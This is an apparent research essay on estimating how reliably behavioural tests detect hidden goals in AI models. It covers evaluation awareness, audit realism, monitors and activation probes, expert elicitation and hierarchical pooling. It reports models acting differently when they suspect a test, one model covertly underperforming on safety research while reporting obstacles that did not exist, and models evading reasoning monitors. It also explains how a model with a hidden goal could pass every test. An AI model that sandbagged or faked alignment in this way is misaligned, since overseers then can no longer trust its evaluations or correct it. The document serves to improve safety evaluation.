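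In some tests even the lower bound is high. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models in a safety test and in similar real coding work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often voiced suspicions that it was being evaluated.

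Estimates of *r* also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. An *r* of 0.6 therefore looks low for a current frontier model facing something as conspicuous as an unguarded server.

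### What models do when they recognize a test

The evidence on *i* is more mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognize a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. A high *r* therefore doesn't imply a low *i*.

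Other results show that recognizing a test does affect a model's behavior. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes testing from conversation in one of their models, misaligned behavior rose moderately. Random changes of the same sort had much less effect, according to the system card passage that Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov's shortform*.

A small experiment on two Anthropic models comes close to measuring *i* directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, the cheating rate fell from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. Dividing each model's rate with the line by its rate without it gives a rough *i* of 0.93 for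 Fable 5.1 and 0.21 for Fable 5.2.

Suppose these values applied to the staged escape and a model recognized the test 90% of the time. With the older model's *i*, the ratios would be 5.4 for a positive result and 0.53 for a negative one. With the newer model's, they would be 2.3 and 0.86, so the test would have lost much of its value between two releases without anyone changing it. Peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and this comparison used a single environment. The results also concern cheating, and a warning may affect cheating differently from a goal the model is trying to hide.

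Recognizing a test can produce positives as well as prevent them. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the test measured whether models respected warnings, and all six did so 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain why. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its inputs, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for an attack.

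A goal test that counted ignored warnings as positives would have flagged many of these runs, whatever the models' goals. Such mistakes are among the other causes, and they could easily make *f* larger than the 0.097 in the example. The match between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them.

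### Making the test more realistic

If evaluators can't control how a model acts when it suspects a test, they can try to make it less suspicious. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried this with Petri, an automated auditor that invents a scenario and simulates the model's user and tools. Petri normally makes up the instructions, tool descriptions and code that the model sees, and these often contain signs that they are artificial. The researchers supplied real ones instead.

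The realism win rate measures how often a judge model mistakes an audit transcript for real use. The judge sees the audit transcript next to a transcript of real use and has to pick the real one, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. In five scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on an impossible coding task, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

The cheating rate did not change significantly. This could mean that being in a test has little effect on whether Sonnet 4.5 cheats, which would make *i* high for this kind of cheating, or that the audits were still not convincing enough. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test, and a win rate of 32.8% means that the judge still identified the audit in about two pairs out of three. However, the judge had an easier task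 than the target because it could compare two transcripts side by side.

Real materials helped much less in a scenario closer to a goal test. When the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The situation itself made the test recognizable. The judge was also suspicious of real harmful conversations. The third condition is therefore likely to have its lowest values in tests for the most dangerous goals, because the scenarios that would reveal such goals look the most contrived.

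### Why awareness depends on the goal

Most of these measurements come from models that, as far as anyone knows, have no hidden goal. A model without a hidden goal has little reason to act differently in a test, so recognizing the test may have little effect on its behavior. But the chain requires the value of *i* for models that do have the goal. A capable model with a hidden goal has the most reason to defeat the test, since a positive result could lead its developers to retrain it or withhold it from release, and it is also the most likely to recognize the test. A value of *i* measured on ordinary models will probably be too high for such a model.

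This violates the last section's assumption that learning whether the target has the goal would not change the evaluator's opinion of the test. It also undermines the fourth step of the chain method, which assumes that role-play and misreadings are equally common in models with and without the goal. A model that is hiding something may instead avoid anything that could look suspicious.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the goal recognizes the staged escape 90% of the time, and that when it does, it behaves so carefully that only a grader's error can produce a positive. In the other 10% of cases the chain works as before, with its third condition satisfied. The sensitivity is then

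$$s = 0.9\times 0.03+0.1\times 0.55=0.082$$

This sensitivity is lower than the false-positive rate of 0.097, so a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85 and count slightly against the goal. An evaluator who thought this version and the original one (*s* = 0.32) equally likely would use the average sensitivity, 0.20, and get ratios of 2.1 for a positive result and 0.88 for a negative one.

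### Models that act alike under test

The extreme case is a model that has the goal but behaves in every test exactly as a model without it would. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that no behavioral test can tell the two apart. The proof assumes that evaluators see only a finite set of interactions, that models may respond to cues that indicate a test, and that there are two models with different aims that respond identically in all the interactions evaluators can see but differently elsewhere.

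The probability of a transcript depends on what the evaluator does and on how the model responds to each message and cue. Both are the same for the two models, so any given transcript is as probable from one model as from the other. Therefore *s* equals *f*, and every result has a weight of zero, no matter how many tests of this kind are run.

Most of this conclusion is already in the third assumption. The proof doesn't show that such pairs are common, and Santos-Grueiro says that it is not a universal impossibility result and does not make behavioral tests uninformative. Its main use for an evaluator is to show that there is a limit to how much passed tests can lower the probability that a model has the goal. Suppose a share *u* of the models with the goal would act exactly like clean models in every available test. The probability that a model with the goal passes them all is then at least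 *u* times the probability that a clean model does, so the combined likelihood ratio can't fall below *u*. If *u* were 0.2, for example, passing any number of tests could divide the odds by at most five, and a 2% starting probability could never fall below about 0.4%.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that explains why realism is worth pursuing. Let *I* be the information, in natural units, that a model's cues give it about whether it is in a test or in real use, when the two are equally likely. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

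$$V\le\sqrt{2I}$$

If the cues pointed the right way 80% of the time, the bound would be about 0.62, which allows almost any deception. If they were right only 55% of the time, the bound would be 0.10, so a model that would copy itself in 30% of comparable real situations would have to do so in at least 20% of tests.

However, the bound covers averages, and a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would satisfy it easily. If its cue appears in one in a thousand real interactions and never in a test, *I* is close to zero, yet the model can still misbehave every time the cue appears. Realistic tests can therefore put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves without ruling out a rare and serious act.

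### Interrogation, written reasoning and activations

Other goal tests depend on different conditions.

| Test | For the goal to produce a positive | Other causes of a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogation | The model can report its goal, the question brings it up, and the model answers honestly or slips | The question suggests the answer, or the model repeats stories about AI |
| Written reasoning | The goal affects behavior through the written steps, the model doesn't disguise them, and the reader notices | The model is reasoning about a hypothetical case or about what the test wants |
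| Activation reading | The model represents the goal internally, and the detector responds to that representation | The detector responds to the subject of the text |

Interrogation depends mainly on the model answering honestly. Li and colleagues, who use direct questions to measure evaluation awareness, write that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer such questions honestly. A model trained to deny its objective, as Anthropic's was, will almost never confess it outright, so interrogation can reveal the objective only if the model slips.

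The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even when the model has no obvious reason to lie. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it classified at most 5% of them as tests, but it classified more than 89% as tests when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. An interrogator who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model recognized almost none of the transcripts as tests.

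Written reasoning looks safer on one of its conditions, that models can't easily disguise it. In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam describes an OpenAI-led study that instructed 13 reasoning models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, which suggests that they had trouble disguising their reasoning on request. The ability may be growing, since OpenAI's later system card describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

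But a goal may never appear in the text, even in disguised form. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on AI safety tasks, GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In an evaluation with otherwise matched tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers had noticed the problem, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it as misalignment.

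The same episode shows how hard it is to list the other causes. A test for whether a model aims to sabotage safety research would have counted the gap as a positive. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. His simpler explanation, which few evaluators would have listed beforehand, is that the model finds the tasks suspect but doesn't want to refuse them openly.

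Activation readings don't rely on the model's written output, and Santos-Grueiro's proof doesn't cover them. Their accuracy depends on whether a detector built from one set of examples responds to the right thing in another, which is doubtful. Heidari and colleagues built detectors of evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the detector separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Its readings barely correlated (below 0.19) with whether the model said it was being tested. Either the models recognized tests without saying so, or the detector was responding to some other difference between benchmark questions and conversations.

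Researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model organism to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, while keeping any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of activation readings, including ten detectors of the kind Heidari and colleagues used, but none reliably predicted the sign.

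The sign may be an imperfect label. The organism gave it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 0.2% of staged scenarios about agents misbehaving. Before this training, the original model had said it suspected an evaluation in 13.5% of its answers to those scenarios. So in some of the detectors' apparent errors, the organism may have recognized the test but left out the sign. Even so, an evaluator has little reason to give this condition a high probability for an activation reading that nobody has tested on known cases.

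### Plausible mechanisms in medicine

Doctors have long argued about how much to trust a treatment on the basis of how it should work. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects them. Critics reply that doctors used aspirin and general anesthesia successfully long before anyone could explain how they worked.

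For a goal test, the chain of conditions is evidence of a mechanism, and trials on models with known goals would be evidence that the goal makes a difference to the result. On the Russo–Williamson view, an evaluator who has only the chain has not established that the test works. The chain still has some value, because setting a weight requires much less evidence than establishing a causal claim. But the history of heart drugs shows that a well-supported mechanism can be badly wrong.

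After a heart attack, patients whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed such drugs believing they would prevent deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary phase received either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

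The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the beats, which was the step they could check. But they overlooked that these drugs can also cause fatal heart rhythms, especially in a damaged heart. Sheshadri and colleagues found something similar in AI auditing, where plausible tools can make an investigation worse.

The chain method has the same weakness. Because *c* can't be negative, the formula in the fourth step never makes *s* smaller than *f*, so it treats a positive result either as evidence for the goal or as no evidence at all. An evaluator who only follows the steps will never discover that a positive result is evidence against the goal. The evaluator has to add the case of a model that recognizes the test and behaves unusually well by hand, as in the calculation that gave a ratio of 0.85.

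Evaluators can measure some of the conditions instead of guessing at them, even without a model organism. They can check the grader against transcripts that people have labeled, and look in the target's transcripts for signs that it noticed the server. They can also run a version of the scenario in which copying the files would not prevent shutdown, and see how often the model copies them anyway. None of these checks would reveal a hidden goal that makes a model behave better when it suspects a test, just as measuring extra heartbeats could not show doctors that the drugs were killing patients.

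## Asking experts how accurate a test is

An evaluator may be able to list the conditions a test depends on but have little idea how probable each one is. People who have built similar tests, or trained models to evade them, may know more, but the evaluator has to turn their knowledge into numbers for *s* and *f*. Engineers and climate scientists have had to turn expert knowledge into numbers for decades, and have developed ways to get those numbers and check them.

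### What to ask

An expert asked how accurate a test is may well answer "fairly", which can't be used in a calculation. To get a number, the evaluator can ask, "Of 100 models with this goal, trained this way, how many would the test flag?" and then ask separately about 100 models without the goal whose training was otherwise the same. The evaluator needs to replace "trained this way" with a description of the training, because an expert who imagines models that show their goal openly will give a higher number than one who imagines models that hide it. It is also best to ask before the experts learn the target model's result, which could bias their view of the test.

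An expert who is asked two questions can put *f* above *s*, which the chain of conditions in the last section did not allow. That answer would have been right in at least one case, which Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, described on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety. His team trained models to have backdoors and asked them whether some incidental feature of a prompt changed their behavior. Models with backdoors were generally more likely to say yes than control models trained on nearly the same data. But among models trained to write insecure code, those with backdoors were less likely to say yes than the controls, perhaps because that training had made them more inclined to lie.

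Experts should give a range as well as a best guess. In a common format, they give three percentiles: a median, a number that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a number that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Asking for a range seems to help even when the evaluator wants a single figure. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, studied 530 experts who had answered questions from their own fields. Combining the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result gave forecasts 46% better than averaging their medians.

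### Fitting a beta distribution

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe belief about a rate. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its density at a rate *x* is proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$. The mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the sum $a+b$ works like a number of models the expert has already seen tested. Suppose an expert answers "60 in 100, and I'm as sure as I would be after seeing 10 models". That corresponds to 6 positives and 4 negatives, so the distribution is Beta(6,4). It puts a 90% chance on a rate between 35% and 83%. (An expert who thought every rate equally likely before seeing the 10 models would end up with Beta(7,5) instead, which has a mean of 58%.)

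If the expert gives percentiles, the evaluator finds the beta distribution that fits them best. For example, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 35%, 61% and 83% fit Beta(6,4). Another expert might give 14%, 63% and 97%, which fit Beta(1.5,1). Both distributions have a mean of 60%, but the second expert's opinion carries only as much weight as test results from two and a half models, so it should change much more than the first once someone runs the test on models with known goals.

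The range matters most for the false-positive rate, where beliefs are usually lopsided. Suppose an expert expects the test to flag 10 in 100 models without the goal, and is as sure of this as if they had seen it tried on 10 such models. The distribution is Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%, a median of 7.4% and a most probable value of zero. The likelihood ratio requires the mean, as the section on expected accuracy showed, so with a mean sensitivity of 60% the ratio is 6. Using the median would give 8.1. An evaluator who had asked only for the most likely false-positive rate would get zero and could not calculate the ratio.

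### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

An evaluator who consults several experts has to decide how much they should influence each other. In the Delphi method, the experts never meet. Each answers anonymously, a coordinator circulates the answers and reasons, and everyone may revise their answer over one or more further rounds. Anonymity stops a senior researcher from dominating the group, though experts may still move their answers toward the middle of the group's range without having learned anything.

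IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi in which experts discuss their reasons between two rounds of private estimates. They investigate the question before the first round, and an analyst combines the estimates from the second. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings, for example when one expert counts an abandoned copying attempt as a positive and another doesn't.

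SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgments, but a facilitator then helps the group settle on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably hold. The group needs no formula to combine answers, but the result depends on how well the facilitator handles forceful people.

### Cooke's classical model

None of these protocols tests how accurate the experts are. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised one that does, called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst then weights each expert by their results on the calibration questions. Reputation is a poor substitute for this test, since good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, as Cooke writes in the magazine Resources.

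Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, set out how the scoring works. If an expert's three percentiles are honest and accurate, 5% of true values should fall below the lowest, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above that. Call these expected shares $e_i$ and the shares that actually occurred $o_i$. For *n* questions the analyst computes

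$$2n\sum_i o_i\ln\frac{o_i}{e_i}$$

and finds the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the calibration score. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges contain every true value, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. If the ranges miss two values at each end, the score falls to 0.10, and if they miss three at each end, to 0.002.

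An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures informativeness, which is how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

Most experts need this kind of check. Nane and Cooke looked at 6,761 forecasts from 49 studies and found that the true values clustered at the lowest and highest percentiles, which means the experts' ranges were too narrow. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

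### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke and a colleague found early on that performance weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same score that had set the weights, and that it also used the same questions, so it couldn't show whether the weights would help with new ones.

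Researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions of interest, so they test the weights on calibration questions they held back. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The combined distributions from performance weights were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but less well calibrated.

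Other researchers have been less impressed. Clemen did a preliminary analysis of 14 studies, removing one question at a time, and performance weights did better in nine, which is not statistically significant. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) also removed one question at a time. According to Colson and Cooke, it found no significant difference across 40 studies, although Lin and Cheng had earlier found one across 28.

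Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The combined forecast then gives tails only 32%, and the analyst scores it on the tail that was removed. Over ten tosses, this makes the combined forecast look about a hundred times less likely than it should.

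The critics also doubt that a handful of questions can identify good experts. Bolger and Rowe (2015) estimate in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title as Bolger and Rowe's paper, objects that their evaluation ignored the public data on how experts had performed. Nane and Cooke accept that ten questions reveal only large differences, but say that the differences usually are large. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

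For a goal test, how close the central estimates are to the truth matters more than how narrow the ranges are, because the weight of a single result depends only on the means of *s* and *f*. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from splitting 62 studies in every possible way, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. They still suggest a modest benefit from performance weights, and equal weights remain a reasonable fallback when no calibration questions exist.

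### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose three experts judge the same staged temptation and give distributions for (*s*, *f*) with means of (0.7, 0.1), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.45). Their likelihood ratios for a positive result are 7, 2 and 1.1, and there are at least three ways to average them.

| What the evaluator averages | Ratio for a positive | Ratio for a negative | Where a positive moves a 2% probability |
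|---|---|---|---|
| *s* and *f*, before dividing | 2.1 | 0.62 | 4.2% |
| The weights (geometric mean of the ratios) | 2.5 | 0.61 | 4.8% |
| The ratios themselves (arithmetic mean) | 3.4 | 0.66 | 6.4% |

Averaging *s* and *f* before taking their ratio gives the belief an evaluator should hold if each expert is equally likely to be right. This is the expected-accuracy rule with three possible tests instead of two, and it is the method to use for a decision. An evaluator can also weight the experts by performance. If the first expert had a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the averages would be 0.60 and 0.19, and the ratio would be 3.2.

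The geometric mean of the experts' ratios, 2.5, is useful for reporting where expert opinion lies. If all three experts started with the same odds and each updated on a positive result, the geometric mean of their final odds would be 2.5 times the starting odds. However, the geometric mean is slightly too strong as a guide to belief here. For an evaluator who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected ratio when the target lacks the goal is 1.08, which is 8% above the 1 that Turing's check requires.

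The arithmetic mean of the ratios is the answer to expect from an expert picked at random. It fails the same check by 34%.

A similar choice arises with ranges. If one expert puts *f* between 2% and 10% and another between 50% and 80%, averaging the endpoints gives 26% to 45%, a range neither of them believes. Averaging the two distributions keeps both possibilities open. Colson and Cooke found that forecasts combined by averaging percentiles failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies, while those combined by averaging distributions with equal weights failed in only one. An evaluator who averaged the endpoints would be far too sure of the false-positive rate when more results came in.

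### Elicitation in AI risk assessment

AI safety researchers have begun to use these protocols, but so far to estimate quantities other than test accuracy. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. They proposed a Delphi process in which language models, instead of human experts, estimate the probability of each claim. They applied their broader method to part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. Seven components all had to hold, so 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers could often reach such figures, and conclude that trying to assign the numbers may improve a safety case more than the numbers do.

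A low estimate weakens a likelihood ratio, but it can defeat an argument that needs every claim to hold. If experts give a goal test a sensitivity of 50%, a positive result is weaker evidence than it would be at a higher sensitivity, but it can still count as evidence.

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a broader scheme by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It breaks a risk into quantities such as the number of attackers, their attempts per year and their chance of success at each stage. Experts follow the IDEA protocol to estimate a most likely value and a range for each. The researchers fit a distribution to each answer, then repeatedly draw random values from all the distributions to see how the total risk varies. The same procedure would work for the chain of conditions a goal test depends on, with experts estimating, for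 example, how often a model with the goal would recognize the scenario.

Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk. A panel of models is cheap and its answers are easier to reproduce, but they can be wrong in the same way every time, and models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes. Cooke's method could help to identify the more reliable models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weighted language models by their answers to calibration questions. The method gave the best balance overall, though not the best result on every measure, and its advantage was clearest when the panel included unreliable models.

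### Model organisms as calibration questions

Cooke's method needs calibration questions whose answers experts can't look up. In one study, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), only the analysts had the answers. For goal tests, questions about unpublished results on model organisms would work.

Suppose a laboratory has trained 20 model organisms with a known goal and 20 clean models, and has run five goal tests on all of them. Before the laboratory publishes the results, an analyst describes the training and the tests to a panel of experts and asks how many models each test flagged in each group. This gives ten questions, the usual number in Cooke's studies. The analyst scores the answers, uses the scores to weight the experts, and applies those weights to the same experts' estimates for the unvalidated test. The experts should make their ranges for these counts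 a little wider than their ranges for the underlying rates, because chance affects how many of 20 models a test flags.

However, the ten counts would not be independent, because they come from the same 40 models. One odd feature of the training could push many of them in the same direction, and an expert could look badly calibrated because of a single mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) offers a correction. Drawing the questions from several laboratories with different training recipes would reduce the dependence itself. The people who trained the models know the answers, so they couldn't take part, even though in a small field they may be some of the best-informed candidates.

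A harder problem is that an expert who is good at predicting how tests perform on organisms that show their goal openly may still be badly wrong about a capable model that hides one. Nane and Cooke's data give some reason to worry about this. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in where the true value fell within an expert's distribution, while differences between experts accounted for only about 2%. The experts tended to be wrong about the same questions, so choosing the best of them would not have helped much with a question that misled everyone.

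### Reasons for distrust

A test's designer often knows it best but has an interest in its success. Designers are also likely to miss the same flaws when estimating a test's accuracy that they missed when building it. Excluding them would lose a lot of knowledge, however, since they have seen the failed early versions and the transcripts that confused the grader. It is better for designers to supply evidence and for other people to supply the estimates. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that safety cases have outside critics whose explicit task is to find flaws. Calibration questions could also measure designers' bias if they covered results from tests that some panel members had designed.

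The experts may also have all read the same few papers. If ten experts' errors have a correlation of, say, 0.6, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.6 independent experts, so their agreement is less reassuring. This overlap would inflate the likelihood ratio if the evaluator multiplied the experts' ratios together as though each were separate evidence, but not if the evaluator averaged their estimates of *s* and *f*, because the average of ten identical opinions is the same opinion. Asking the experts which results they relied on would show how much their evidence overlaps.

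The most direct evidence against expert judgment concerns emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from narrow fine-tuning. Before publishing the discovery, Evans's team surveyed researchers who hadn't heard of it, and they did not expect it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues call the result "highly unexpected" in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and take it as a sign of critical gaps in the understanding of alignment. Evans told 80,000 Hours, in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. His team found the effect while studying something else. If experts can't foresee what a small amount of fine-tuning does to a model's character, their estimates of how often a test would catch a hidden goal may be no better.

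Some people dispute how surprising the result was. *On Emergent Misalignment* describes people on Twitter who claimed afterwards that everyone had expected it, and rejects most of those claims as hindsight. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argues that the effect was smaller than the headlines suggested, because the researchers had selected the test questions by hand. The main model gave misaligned answers to about 6% of a set of questions fixed in advance, compared with 20% of the selected ones. But the commenter grants that even about 5% could be surprising, because the questions had so little to do with insecure code.

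The survey is weaker evidence about experts in general. Evans calls it "a little survey", and his team ran it because they already had a result they found surprising, so it can't show how often experts are wrong about ordinary results. It also covered a phenomenon nobody had described before, whereas an expert on a goal test knows what the test is and what kind of model it is meant to detect. An expert who gave emergent misalignment a 10% chance would still be well calibrated if about one in ten of their 10% predictions came true. A fairer measure would be a running record of forecasts about model organisms, made before anyone knew which results would be surprising.

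## Borrowing from validated tests with a hierarchical model

Suppose researchers have measured the sensitivity of five staged temptations on model organisms, and an evaluator wants to use a sixth that nobody has validated. Hierarchical pooling estimates a test's accuracy partly from the measured accuracies of similar tests, so it can use the five sensitivities as evidence about the sixth. It also accounts for how much those accuracies differ, because tests that vary widely are a poor guide to how a new one will perform. Medical statisticians use the same approach to combine studies of diagnostic tests.

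### The model

A sensitivity must be between 0 and 1, so the model uses log-odds, which can take any value. The log-odds of *s*, written logit(*s*), are ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). They are 0 for a sensitivity of 50%, 1.4 for 80% and −1.4 for 20%.

If test *k* detects $x_k$ of the $n_k$ model organisms that researchers try it on, the model is

$$x_k\sim\text{Binomial}(n_k,s_k)\qquad\text{logit}(s_k)\sim N(\mu,\tau^2)\qquad\mu\sim N(\mu_0,\omega^2)$$

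The binomial distribution accounts for chance variation in a small trial. Within a family of tests, such as staged temptations, the true sensitivities vary around a center $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The centers of different families vary around an overall average, $\mu_0$, with a standard deviation of $\omega$. The evaluator starts with vague beliefs about $\mu_0$, $\tau$ and $\omega$, and updates them using the data from all the tests at once.

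Giving every test in a family the same distribution assumes the tests are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any data, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to be more accurate than another.

Medical models often assume less. Derezea, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analysis of networks of diagnostic tests with binary and continuous results*, let each test have its own average accuracy and pool only information about how much accuracy varies between studies. This lets them include a test with a single study, although they warn that it works well only when there are many tests. Their model would give no useful estimate for a test with no studies, because nothing in it connects that test's average to the averages of the other tests. Estimating the accuracy of an unvalidated goal test therefore requires the stronger assumption that the averages come from a common distribution.

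### Shrinkage

For a test with some data of its own, the model combines the test's result with the family's center. If the evaluator knows *μ* and *τ*, the estimated log-odds are approximately

$$w_k\,y_k+(1-w_k)\,\mu\qquad\text{where}\qquad w_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_k}$$

Here $y_k$ is the measured log-odds and $v_k$ is its sampling variance, roughly $1/(n_k s_k(1-s_k))$. Suppose the family has a center of 0.52 in log-odds, or 63%, and a spread *τ* of 1.37. A test that caught 9 of 10 model organisms has a *w* of 0.63, so its estimate falls from 90% to 83%. If it had caught 90 of 100, *w* would be 0.94 and its estimate 89%. Statisticians call this pull toward the center shrinkage. They call the method partial pooling because it falls between estimating every test separately and giving them all the same average.

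Shrinkage reduces the total error, and it helps most when each test has little data. *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) derives the size of the gain for a simplified case with normally distributed measurement errors and correlated true values. By its formula, for ten groups whose true values have a correlation of 0.5, shrinking toward the shared average cuts the expected total squared error by 47% when each group has one measurement, but by only 12% when each has ten.

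An individual test can still end up with a worse estimate. The estimate for a test that caught 2 of 10 organisms would move from 20% to 29%. If that test's scenario has a flaw that the others lack, 20% was probably closer to the truth.

### Why an unvalidated test doesn't get the family average

A test without data has $n_k=0$ and an infinite sampling variance, so *w* is zero and the formula returns *μ*, the family average. The new test's own sensitivity could be anywhere in the family's range, so the evaluator needs the predictive distribution, which combines uncertainty about *μ* with the spread of tests around it.

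Take five validated tests with the following illustrative accuracies, and ignore sampling error.

| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The log-odds of the sensitivities are 2.20, 1.39, 0.41, 0 and −1.39. Their mean is 0.52 and their standard deviation is 1.37. With five values, an 80% interval extends 1.53 standard errors each way (the figure comes from a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom). For the center of the family, the interval is

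$$0.52\pm1.53\times\frac{1.37}{\sqrt5}$$

which converts back to sensitivities of 0.40 to 0.81. For a new member of the family, it is

$$0.52\pm1.53\times1.37\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac15}$$

or 0.14 to 0.94. The evaluator can be fairly confident that a typical test in this family is better than useless at finding the goal, and still have very little idea how sensitive the new one is.

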